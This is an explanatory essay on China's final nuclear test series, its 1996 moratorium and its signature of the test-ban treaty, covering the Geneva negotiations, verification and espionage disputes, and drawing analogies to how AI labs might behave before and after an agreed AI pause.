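# China's last nuclear tests, the 1996 test ban and what they suggest about AI pauses

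## Nuclear tests, test bans and the question about AI pauses

China exploded 45 nuclear devices between 1964 and 1996, all at Lop Nur in the west of the country, according to *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia, 1997), a study for the US Congress. On 29 July 1996, the day of the last explosion, the government declared a moratorium, a halt to testing that a state can end whenever it chooses. On 24 September, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. It has never ratified the treaty, meaning that it has not formally accepted it as binding. In February 2026, a senior American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China called the charge groundless.

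China tested nuclear weapons until two months before it signed the 1996 test ban, which raises the question of whether it would also rush AI development before accepting a pause. The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have at least begun to talk about limits on AI, though they are far from agreeing to a pause. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that he and President Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

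An AI pause is a temporary halt, agreed or declared, to training or deploying AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Like a test ban, it would start on a particular date, which developers would probably expect. The notice period is the time between when a limit is first expected and when it takes effect, and a sprint is a faster pace of work during that time. The test ban had a long notice period. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the start of formal talks to January 1994, about 32 months before the treaty opened for signature. After China's test of 8 June 1996, the state news agency Xinhua also announced China's own deadline, saying in a dispatch quoted by The Independent that China would test once more before September and then stop. An AI laboratory that expected a cap on training could similarly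 bring its largest training run forward.

### What a test tells a weapons designer

A nuclear test shows whether a device works and how large its yield is. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release as much. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. Medalia, drawing on American experience, lists other reasons to test, including checking that a warhead is safe in an accident, seeing what an explosion does to military equipment, and trying out warheads with artificially aged material. Outsiders who know only the size of a small explosion usually cannot tell the purpose of the test.

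Modern thermonuclear weapons have two stages. The primary runs on nuclear fission and ignites the secondary, which produces most of the yield. In boosting, hydrogen gas fuses inside the primary and releases neutrons, which cause more fission and sharply raise the yield.

Once a state has a working weapon of this kind, its designers turn mainly to making it smaller and lighter for the same yield. According to an estimate Medalia cites, each extra kilogram at the front end of the American Trident II submarine missile reduces its range by about two nautical miles. A light warhead can go on a submarine missile, whose size the launch tube limits, or on a small mobile missile that can cross more bridges and be hidden in more places. One missile can also carry several light warheads.

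Designers make warheads lighter by shrinking components and using less material or lighter materials. Each change moves the design further from those that have already worked, so designers want to test the new version with an explosion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021) argues that states cannot deploy new models with full confidence unless they have tested the design, and that the problem is worse for states with less advanced science. Maintaining an existing warhead is easier, and states with strong laboratories can do it without explosions.

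So a test ban hurts a state much more when it is on the verge of a new generation of warheads than when it has just finished one. China was on the verge of one in the early 1990s. It was developing new mobile and submarine missiles that needed light warheads, and Medalia judged that without the final test series most of the advances he describes "might well have been foreclosed". China also had less testing experience than most of its rivals. It conducted 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France, though Britain also conducted only 45.

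### Moratorium, signature, ratification and entry into force

A moratorium is the least binding way for a state to hold back from nuclear testing. The Government of China's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) starts a moratorium on 30 July 1996, but it sets no end date and does not provide for inspections. A government can withdraw such a promise with another announcement. The United States has kept its own moratorium since 1992, but on 30 October 2025 Trump said that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

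Signing a treaty creates a weak legal duty. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, obliges a signatory to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Kritsiotis sets out the text in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*. For the test ban, the clearest breach would be a nuclear explosion. It is much less clear whether digging a tunnel for one would count. *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* describes the obligation as vague and points out that the article does not specify when a state has breached it or what follows from a breach. China has been in this position since it signed the test ban in September 1996.

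Ratification is one of the ways a state consents to be bound by a treaty under Article 14 of the convention (UK Foreign Office, 1980). But the CTBT is not yet in force, so for now a state that ratifies it still has only the duty in Article 18. For states that have consented to be bound, that article applies only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed", while the clause on signatories has no such condition. Read literally, this might let a state that ratified in the 1990s argue that three decades of waiting have released it. China could not make that argument, because it has signed the treaty but not ratified it. States can also revoke their ratification, as Russia did (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

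The whole treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, 180 days after the last of the 44 states with nuclear technology named in its Annex 2 has ratified it. In July 2026 the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the treaty's monitoring system and prepares for its entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty still lacked ratifications from nine Annex 2 states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The American Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Chinese ratification alone would therefore not bring the ban into force, so China would give up less by ratifying but would also achieve less.

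If the remaining states ratified, each party would be fully bound by Article I "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Parties could also request on-site inspections. A state could still withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

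### What the ban covers and what monitors can detect

Article I sets no minimum size for the nuclear explosions it bans. Under the reading known as zero yield, it forbids any explosion, however small, with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of fissions sets off a larger round. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group, traces this reading to the negotiating record and to a proposal that President Clinton made in August 1995.

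Subcritical experiments fall below that line. In them, scientists use chemical explosives to put plutonium under great pressure without starting a self-sustaining reaction. According to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for Congress, the United States held 28 of them between 1997 and August 2014 and maintains that the treaty allows them. Russia reportedly holds them too. This complicates accusations of cheating, because a state that is digging and bringing in instruments at an old test site may be preparing something the treaty permits.

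The CTBTO's International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the ocean, and radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in February 2026 that the system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above. Seismologists can sometimes detect much smaller explosions at known test sites, where they can compare new signals with those from past explosions. A tester can make detection harder by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

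A state that cheated on a test ban could learn something useful from small tests, but much less than from a full-yield test of a new two-stage warhead. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield fission devices. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could pursue improved implosion designs and prove compact weapons.

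### Timeline, 1964 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | China conducts its first nuclear test | Government of China |
| January 1994 | Formal test ban talks begin in Geneva | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 8 June 1996 | China tests and announces one more test before a moratorium | The Independent |
| 29 July 1996 | China conducts its last declared test and declares a moratorium from the next day | Government of China |
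| 24 September 1996 | The CTBT opens for signature; the United States signs first and China second | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| October 1999 | The US Senate rejects the treaty | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2019 | The US State Department voices "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur | Liang |
| 22 June 2020 | Monitors record two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart | Liang |
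| 6 February 2026 | The United States directly accuses China of a nuclear test on that day in 2020 | Liang |
| 19 November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States promise dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms control talks | The Korea Times |

### Three readings of China's conduct

These dates fit more than one account of what China was doing, and the accounts point to different expectations about an AI pause.

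One reading is that China rushed through the tests it wanted before the ban, signed, and then cheated by testing in secret at yields too small for outsiders to identify. If that is right, an AI pause would bring a rush beforehand and hidden training runs afterwards, and would achieve little without strong verification. This reading depends on what has happened at Lop Nur since July 1996, especially the disputed event of 2020.

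Another interpretation is that China rushed to finish its tests and then complied with the ban. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) describes the last series as an effort to get smaller, more potent warheads while China could still test. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank with hawkish views on nuclear weapons, quotes the Chinese weapons designer Xue Bencheng, who called a 1996 test "a great spanning leap" that made smaller warheads possible. China also put up with widespread criticism for testing when almost no other country was, which suggests that it badly wanted the results. On this account, China could stop because it had what it needed. Someone designing an AI pause would then focus mostly on keeping the notice period short.

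The third reading is that China showed restraint, giving up tests its designers still had a use for because it cared about its standing with other states. Beijing's own account is close to this. Its 1996 statement presents the moratorium as a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons, and China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state press for the thirtieth anniversary, praises China's restraint and reliability. A government's praise of itself is weak evidence of its motives. The timing is slightly better evidence, because China declared its moratorium before any treaty obliged it to stop. Poole (1996), in *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*, reported that day that negotiators in Geneva still had no text that India and China would accept. Evidence that Chinese designers had to leave work unfinished would support this reading much more strongly.

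The second and third accounts can both be partly true, since a state can hurry through the tests it needs most and still give up others it wanted. But China may not have hurried. Medalia found that China tested more often from 1992 to 1996, when a ban looked first plausible and then probable, than in the decade before, but still "well within the historical rate". China had new missiles to arm regardless of a ban, and it might have carried out much the same tests without the prospect of one.

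## China's last nuclear tests, 1992 to 1996

China set off no nuclear explosions in 1991 and nine between 21 May 1992 and 29 July 1996. For much of that time it was the only country testing. Russia had declared a moratorium in 1990, Britain stopped after 1991, and the United States stopped after September 1992 (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*). France had also paused and did not resume until 1995.

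### The nine tests

The yields below are estimates by outsiders, which the Wisconsin Project collected in 1999.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Days since previous test | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1992 | 660–1,000 | more than 500 | Warhead for the DF-31 or DF-41 missile |
| 25 September 1992 | 1–20 | 127 | General aim of the series |
| 5 October 1993 | 40–80 | 375 | General aim of the series |
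| 10 June 1994 | 10–100 | 248 | General aim of the series |
| 7 October 1994 | 40–150 | 119 | Possibly a better submarine missile |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | 220 | General aim of the series |
| 17 August 1995 | 20–80 | 94 | General aim of the series |
| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | 296 | General aim of the series |
| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | 51 | General aim of the series |

The general aim of the tests was to develop smaller, lighter warheads. Western accounts rarely give the purpose of individual tests. The Wisconsin Project ties the first test in this period to the DF-31 or DF-41, intercontinental missiles then in development. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that some arms control specialists linked the October 1994 test to China's submarine missiles, though the paper called this speculation. The most detailed work is *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* by Hui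 Zhang (2025), a Beijing-trained physicist now at Harvard. It uses Chinese-language sources to examine the purpose of every test up to 1996.

The yield ranges are wide because outsiders had to work backwards from the seismic waves. A common rule of thumb is

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where *a* depends on the rock around the device and on how strongly the ground beneath the test site absorbs the waves. Doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only about 0.23. Two seismologists who agree on the magnitude but disagree by 0.23 about *a* will therefore publish yields that differ by a factor of two. This is probably enough to explain why some estimates of the last test go up to about 10 kilotons while the Wisconsin Project's list has 1 to 5. American seismologists had much more experience with their own test site in Nevada than with Lop Nur, and a rule that fits one site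 can mislead at another. The sources for Johnston, in *Database of nuclear tests, China-PRC*, include a 1992 paper on exactly this bias at Lop Nur.

Estimates of the yield of the first test in the series also differ. The Los Angeles Times (1993) put it at about one megaton (1,000 kilotons), while the US Pacific Command's history for 1992, published by the Nautilus Institute, gives about 660 kilotons. Both figures are far above the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted for their own underground tests.

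Knowing whether the last test yielded 5 or 10 kilotons wouldn't reveal much about its purpose. At a meeting in Beijing in 1993, the American weapons physicist Ray Kidder listed about one kiloton as enough to test the primary of a thermonuclear weapon at reduced yield. An explosion of either size could have tested a primary or something else.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for all of China's nuclear tests range from 45 to 47. At the same Beijing meeting, Chinese weapons scientists counted 38 tests up to June 1993, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*. Seven more followed, bringing the total to 45. The council, an American environmental group that also worked on nuclear disarmament, had sent six people to the meeting to talk to designers from the Chinese weapons laboratories.

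Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* lists 47 tests, of which 36 took place in the years up to 1990. The Chinese scientists' count also gives 36 for those years, after subtracting the two tests of 1992 from their figure of 38. The two counts therefore differ only on the last series, for which Atomic Archive lists eleven tests and the Chinese scientists nine.

One list may have more tests than another for at least two reasons. It may count devices fired together in a salvo as separate tests, or it may include events that other lists omit. Johnston's database has codes for both cases. An event of the second kind may have happened in early September 1995. CIA analysts thought China had probably conducted a nuclear test then and considered three explanations of its purpose, according to Richelson's summary of a report from that November. The table above has no test in September 1995.

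*The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), a review of Zhang's book, gives Zhang's total as 46. Counts also differed at the time. American intelligence called the October 1994 test China's 40th, but the Chinese designers counted it as the 41st.

### Whether China tested faster

Whether China's nine nuclear tests in four years were a burst of activity depends on when the count starts and what it is compared with.

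| Period | Tests | Years | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981–1990 | 9 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| January 1991–29 July 1996 | 9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 21 May 1992–29 July 1996 | 9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| January 1991–December 1993 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| January 1994–29 July 1996 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

China tested about 80 percent more often than in the 1980s if the count starts in January 1991, and more than twice as often if it starts in May 1992. The second figure somewhat overstates the increase, because the period begins and ends with a test and leaves out the preceding sixteen months without tests. Counting the eight intervals between the nine tests, over 4.2 years, gives a rate of 1.9 tests a year.

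The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. At its 1980s rate, China would be expected to hold five tests between January 1991 and July 1996. If tests came at random around that rate, nine or more would occur in about 7 percent of such periods. Atomic Archive counts eleven tests, and eleven or more would occur in between 1 and 2 percent. This is only a rough check because governments schedule their tests, but the increase from the 1980s rate looks suggestive with a count of nine and fairly clear with a count of eleven.

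China also tested twice a year in the late 1970s, when no ban was in prospect, which makes it harder to argue that it was racing to finish before the ban in the 1990s. Medalia had this sort of comparison in mind when he judged that the pace of the 1990s was within the historical rate.

But most of the tests in the late 1970s were above ground. Atomic Archive lists 47 Chinese tests, of which 23 were above ground and 24 underground. China stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980, so the 20 tests listed from 1981 onwards were all underground. That leaves four underground tests before 1981, and even if all four took place between 1976 and 1980, China was testing underground less than once a year. Underground tests also take longer to prepare. Each needs a deep shaft or tunnel, which takes months to dig and is usually ruined by the explosion, while a bomber can drop devices over the same patch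 of desert repeatedly. The fairest comparison therefore seems to be between underground tests alone, which China carried out about twice as often in 1992–1996 as in any earlier period of similar length.

China's pace was still slow by the standards of the superpowers. The Chinese scientists pointed out in 1993 that the United States had averaged about 20 tests a year. China's pace also did not climb steadily as the ban approached. It tested twice in 1992, once in 1993 and twice in each of the next three years. The only sign of a rush at the end is that the gap between the two tests in a year shrank, from 127 days in 1992 to 119 in 1994, 94 in 1995 and 51 in 1996. Four gaps are too few to show much of a trend, but the last and shortest came after China had publicly given itself until September to finish.

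China also seems to have planned to test faster than it did. Cheng (1995), in *China continues bomb tests in Xinjiang*, reported that Beijing had scheduled five tests for 1995. Her article appeared in a small Australian activist weekly and would be weak evidence by itself, but American intelligence reports from the same period are consistent with it. Richelson's summaries include an October 1994 article on delays to the Chinese programme, a March 1995 article on China's need to test soon to keep to its schedule, and a July 1995 article on whether it could complete an "ambitious" schedule for that year. The test due in March took place in mid-May. By the end of 1995 China had carried out two tests, or three if the doubtful one in September is counted.

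The record of explosions probably understates how urgently China wanted to test, because a state may want to test faster than its drilling crews, instruments or designers allow.

### When the hurry began

The earliest dated evidence of a decision to speed up testing is an article from 19 February 1993, "China: Accelerated Nuclear Testing Schedule", in the National Intelligence Daily, a top-secret bulletin that went to about two hundred American officials. According to Richelson, the article reported that China was planning to test faster, and it linked the decision to growing international pressure for a comprehensive ban in 1996.

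The best-known document on the subject is a later joint memorandum by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, titled "Chinese Nuclear Testing: Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban". The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, dates it to 30 September 1994. China conducted its next test one week later. In the introduction, the agencies connected the faster testing with the modernisation of China's weapons and the coming treaty.

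These documents show what American analysts believed, but they are much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders decided. Censors removed most of the memorandum before its release, so outsiders can't check whether the analysts had a Chinese source for the motive or inferred it from the timing. The analysts did have some inside information, because the July 1995 article covered the worries of officials at the test base. Richelson thinks this probably came from intercepted communications, an informant or both.

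Chinese sources from 1993 confirm that people in and around the weapons programme were thinking about a deadline. At the Beijing meeting in June, the scientists told the Americans that China might consider stopping by a fixed date, possibly as early as September 1996, if all the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. They said they needed a few more tests for their work on insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident, and weren't sure they could finish by 1996. The hosts had asked that the discussion stay out of the newspapers, so they may have been franker than officials could be in public. The Federation of American Scientists has since put the account online.

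One of the Chinese participants asked whether a quota of perhaps 20 tests, with no time limit, would be more reasonable than a ban after three years. At two tests a year, China would have taken about ten years to use up such a quota. For a state that tests slowly, a limit on the number of tests is much less restrictive than a limit on time, and it removes most of the reason to hurry. The Americans did not offer a quota, and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the Chinese scientists that if China kept testing after 1996, the United States, Britain, France and Russia would probably test again too.

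In the same year the arms control scholar Shen Dingli published *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响* ("The possible effects of the Clinton administration on China's nuclear tests") in the journal of Fudan University in Shanghai (Shen 1993). He expected Clinton to favour an end to American testing and perhaps to hasten it. He thought that this, together with the wish of non-nuclear states for an early treaty, could affect China's own tests, and he discussed several ways China could respond. One academic doesn't speak for the government, but the article shows that by 1993 Chinese experts could discuss the coming ban in print as a planning problem.

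The hurry therefore began by February 1993 at the latest, more than three years before the treaty opened for signature. It is less clear whether the first two tests were part of it. The US Congress did not set September 1996 as the legal end date for American testing until October 1992, after both of China's tests that year. Designers also need years to prepare a new warhead for its first test, so work on the device tested in May 1992 must have started when a ban was a distant prospect. China had other reasons to want better weapons at the time. Medalia, in his study for the Congressional Research Service, mentions India's nuclear programme and Taiwan's growing interest in formal independence.

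Most plausibly, China was already developing a new generation of warheads when the ban became likely, and then sped up its remaining tests to finish them in time. Seven of the nine tests came after the American report of February 1993. If China had not expected a ban, it might have carried out the same seven tests over six or eight years instead of three and a half.

### China's reasons and the foreign response

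Chinese officials defended the tests to the Los Angeles Times in October 1994, saying that China had the fewest warheads of the nuclear powers and needed to test to close the technological gap with the other four. The newspaper put China's arsenal at about 300 warheads.

The weapons scientists had made a fuller version of this case to their American visitors the year before. They argued that the United States had tested about a thousand times and China 38 times, so the United States and Russia should stop first, whatever other countries did. Washington wanted another 15 tests to keep its weapons safe, and other countries might have their own needs, so the Americans shouldn't set the timetable alone. A ban that came while the American and Russian arsenals were still more than ten times as large as anyone else's would, they said, preserve that advantage. The scientists also thought that a promise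 by every nuclear power not to use nuclear weapons first mattered more than the tests.

This complaint about fairness has some force, and Paine conceded at the meeting that the Chinese were right on that point. But it doesn't fully explain China's conduct. The gap that was supposed to justify testing was about as wide as ever when China stopped in 1996, so something else must have determined when China had tested enough.

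China declined to join the other nuclear powers' testing moratoria. When Clinton extended the American moratorium in July 1993, he warned that he would have the Department of Energy prepare new tests if another country carried out a test. American intelligence described China's response that month as noncommittal. In the autumn, as American officials reported test preparations at Lop Nur, Clinton urged China in a speech to the UN General Assembly not to go ahead.

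China tested on 5 October. Douglas Paal, who had handled Asian affairs on President Bush's National Security Council, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the public appeal was "particularly clumsy" and guaranteed the test would take place. Other American specialists on China thought the U.S. government could have hoped for a delay at most.

Within hours Clinton ordered the department to prepare to test the following year. According to the White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993), the final decision would depend on how much more tests would contribute to the safety of American weapons, how far China and others responded to the appeal for a moratorium, and progress in the treaty talks. China tested again eight months later, and the United States never carried out those tests.

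The main change over the next year was in how China presented its tests. China itself announced its June 1994 test, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) called a break with tradition, and promised in the same statement to keep negotiating a ban. Patricia Lewis, who ran a verification research centre in London, warned that the test could delay the talks by months and help those in France who wanted to resume testing. That October, a senior Chinese official reaffirmed that China would stop testing by 1996, or earlier if the negotiators finished the treaty before then.

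The test of 15 May 1995 was perhaps the most provocative of the series. Four days earlier, more than 170 countries had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and the nuclear powers had promised restraint in testing. China took this to mean it could test until the test ban was ready, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said so within hours of the explosion.

Japan was the only country to impose a material penalty on China. Ten days after the May test, CIA economists reported that Tokyo, under pressure from the public and the prime minister's coalition partners, might cut its grant aid to China below the previous year's amount. Japan did suspend part of its aid, but this did not prevent the test of August 1995 or the two of 1996. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion piece in The Japan Times, mentions that some observers later credited the suspension with helping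 to bring China to sign the treaty, though its author was not persuaded. Foreign pressure may have made Beijing keener to finish testing and end the criticism, but there is no sign that it persuaded China to cancel a test.

China carried out another nuclear test on 8 June 1996, two days after its ambassador dropped a demand that was holding up the talks in Geneva. It then kept exactly to its promise of just one more test before September.

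### The espionage dispute

How much China needed its last tests depends partly on where its warhead designs came from. In 1999 a US House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen secret information about the W-88, the warhead of the American Trident II submarine missile. According to the Wisconsin Project, the information China allegedly obtained from the Los Alamos laboratory in the mid-1980s was general but secret, and covered the warhead's weight, size, explosive power and internal layout.

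According to *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, which reproduces the committee's text, the tests of 1992 to 1996 started a debate inside the US government about whether China had based its new warheads on stolen information. In 1995 a stranger approached the CIA and gave it an official Chinese document, marked secret, that contained specific design information on the W-88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why China would want to reveal that it had this information.

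Similar suspicions had arisen earlier. According to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1999), the FBI was investigating in 1981 whether secrets of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly through radiation, had leaked from the Livermore laboratory.

The document is good evidence that China had information about the W-88, but much weaker evidence that China copied the warhead. The Wisconsin Project notes that American analysts believed China had tested a device with similar characteristics in the mid-1990s, but also that China had not built a weapon system from the stolen information. The similarity could have arisen without copying, because anyone who wants to fit a powerful warhead into the narrow nose of a missile faces the same physics and is likely to end up with roughly the same shape and weight.

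Zhang's history supports the view that China's smaller warheads came more from its own work. He traces that work test by test and concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some outside experts have suggested. According to Zhao's review, Chinese designers had already developed a neutron bomb by 1988, so they did not need American blueprints to think of a lighter warhead. But Zhang relies on published Chinese sources, which are unlikely to record espionage, so his history can't rule out that stolen information helped.

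This dispute matters less for explaining why China hurried than its intensity suggests. Designers could learn from a description of a foreign warhead what is achievable, and avoid some dead ends. They still wouldn't know whether their own version worked, with their own plutonium, explosives and machining. If China did steal the design, that might help explain how it got so far with so few tests, but it would still have had to carry out those tests before the ban.

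### Finished or cut short

It is unclear whether China stopped testing because its designers had what they wanted or because time ran out. There is evidence for both explanations, some of it from the same people.

In June 1993 the Chinese scientists said that they needed only a few more tests for their work on explosives and did not want to continue indefinitely. China then carried out seven more. The warhead designer Xue Bencheng strongly praised what one of the 1996 tests had achieved. China also announced that it would carry out exactly one more test, did so seven weeks later and stopped testing the same day, so it seems to have been completing a planned series.

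The tests also seem to have produced good technical results. The National Institute for Public Policy, relying on the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis, estimates that Chinese warheads developed by about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms and had yields in the hundreds of kilotons. Zhang found that China can make lighter warheads than some had thought, which implies that the programme made further progress after that. The last test series was its final chance to prove new designs with full-scale explosions.

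However, the same scientists doubted in 1993, before the programme ran into delays, that they could finish by 1996. If China planned five tests for 1995, it had three left at the end of the year and carried out only two in 1996. That left it at least one test short, unless the doubtful event of September 1995 was also a test. CIA analysts considered twice, in October 1994 and July 1995, how delays to the tests might affect China's willingness to join a ban. They evidently thought that Beijing might give its tests priority over the ban, but China signed on the day the treaty opened.

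A retrospective by the veteran weapons engineer Yu Daguang also hints that work was unfinished thirteen years after the last test. Yu (2009), in *我国核武器工程的开创* ("The founding of China's nuclear weapons engineering"), describes the first generation of Chinese weapons as complete, with several models approved, produced and delivered to the troops. For the second generation, which includes the warheads of the 1990s, he describes the state of development, the foundation already in place and the prospects, as an engineer would for work in progress. But the remaining work may have been engineering and production, which don't need nuclear explosions.

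Kulacki argues more broadly in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* that each well-run test teaches designers something about nuclear explosions, and that China has had far fewer of those lessons than the United States or Russia. If so, China gave up something of value by stopping at 45 tests. But the same would have been true if it had stopped at 55, so this argument doesn't show that the halt interrupted any particular project.

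Most likely, the designers got the tests they needed most and lost some that they would have liked. Chinese leaders had disappointed them before. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led China through the 1980s, the government ended work on two types of tactical warhead and decided not to deploy the neutron bomb after its designers had made it work. Zhao says that Deng and other officials judged that such weapons had too low a threshold for use and didn't fit China's focus on deterrence. Deng told the armed forces in 1985 to be patient. So if designers still had uses for more tests in 1996, that alone would not mean that a foreign deadline had forced the government to stop testing.

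Computers may also have made it easier to stop. According to the Japan Times piece, its writer had assumed that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests. The piece cites a New York Times report that in 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests if it would sign the treaty. This second-hand account doesn't establish that China accepted or received anything, but the Chinese designers were certainly interested in the idea. At the June 1993 meeting, one of them asked whether computer models could replace real tests. Paine replied that they could for existing weapons, but that American experts disagreed about how far anyone could go in designing new ones.

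## The Geneva negotiations, the moratorium and China's signature

Negotiators began work on the test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 25 January 1994. The conference had 38 members and worked by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty. The five declared nuclear powers also met privately every week. Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel in the Chinese army who served on China's delegation, calls the talks the first important multilateral disarmament negotiation in which China took part from beginning to end (*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, 1998).

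China started with a long list of demands and eventually dropped several, including a treaty article on not using nuclear weapons first and a network of monitoring satellites. Its most important demands concerned which explosions to ban, how to start an inspection, and which states had to join before the ban took effect.

### Zero yield

The nuclear powers all wanted to keep their weapons in working order under a ban, and most wanted to keep setting off very small explosions to do so. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks by Johnson (2009), who covered them from Geneva, gives the limits that four of the powers sought in private meetings in 1994. The United States wanted to allow explosions with the force of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons.

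China refused to name a figure, though other negotiators understood that it would want perhaps 500 tons if the treaty allowed any yield. It proposed banning every weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". Read literally, this would have been stricter than zero yield, because even a subcritical experiment releases a tiny amount of energy from fission. China worried that more advanced states would use any loophole to keep improving their weapons. But its own wording left a loophole by covering only weapon tests, so China could still have carried out nuclear explosions for civilian purposes.

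In March 1995 Australia proposed the wording that became Article I, which banned nuclear explosions of any size. Britain and France withdrew their demand for occasional safety tests in April. In June William Perry, the American defence secretary, acknowledged that Washington was considering allowing tests with yields as high as several hundred tons. Non-aligned states rejected any such allowance, and France caused an international outcry by announcing that it would resume testing. Johnson credits the protests with pushing Clinton to commit to zero yield that August. France also committed to zero yield.

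China took most of another year to accept the Australian wording. It had to drop its phrase about releasing nuclear energy and agree to ban "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests. Its concession on peaceful explosions in June 1996 removed the main obstacle. On 1 August Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, listed both changes among China's compromises, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, had just spoken of "a true-zero-yield treaty". Sha did not object, but he did not say in his own words how small an explosion the treaty would ban, and the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

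### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for science and for industries such as mining. According to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), Sha argued that the technology had great potential for a country with a large population and territory but relatively few natural resources. He also thought no arms control treaty should hold back a member's economy. Other states objected that a peaceful explosion was hard to tell apart from a weapon test. Sha agreed that this was a problem but thought it could be solved.

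China had little support for its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Scientists from Russia's atomic ministry gave it arguments, but Russian diplomats said only that they would not oppose a consensus. At the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Australia circulated a paper against such explosions, which 41 states co-sponsored. The paper noted that no member had an active programme and that the International Atomic Energy Agency had received no requests for help with one. China therefore had little to lose in the near term by giving way, which made the demand a useful bargaining chip.

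On 6 June 1996 Sha told the conference that China would accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions so that negotiators could finish the treaty by their 28 June deadline. In return, he wanted a later conference of the treaty's members to consider allowing such explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban* reported that the offer also depended on changes to the inspection rules, which verification specialists said would make suspicious activity harder to monitor. The United States responded that the offer required concessions by Russia and the West, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests*.

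The treaty includes the review China asked for. As the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains, the treaty's review conference must consider whether to allow peaceful nuclear explosions if any member requests it. But the first conference comes ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not happened, so China has never had a chance to make the request.

### Inspections and foreign intelligence

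If monitors record a suspicious tremor, a treaty member can ask for an on-site inspection, and a 51-member Executive Council votes on whether to send a team. China wanted to restrict the evidence a member could use in its request and to raise the number of votes needed to approve an inspection.

China's main objection was to national technical means, the satellites, seismometers and other instruments that a state runs for itself. For more than two years it opposed giving them any role. Sha argued that only a few advanced countries had them and could choose whom to use them against, whereas every member could see the data from the International Monitoring System. In June 1996 he conceded that they might play a supplementary role if the data were technical and verifiable. He would not accept evidence from spies, and told the conference on 1 August that "China will never allow legitimizing espionage".

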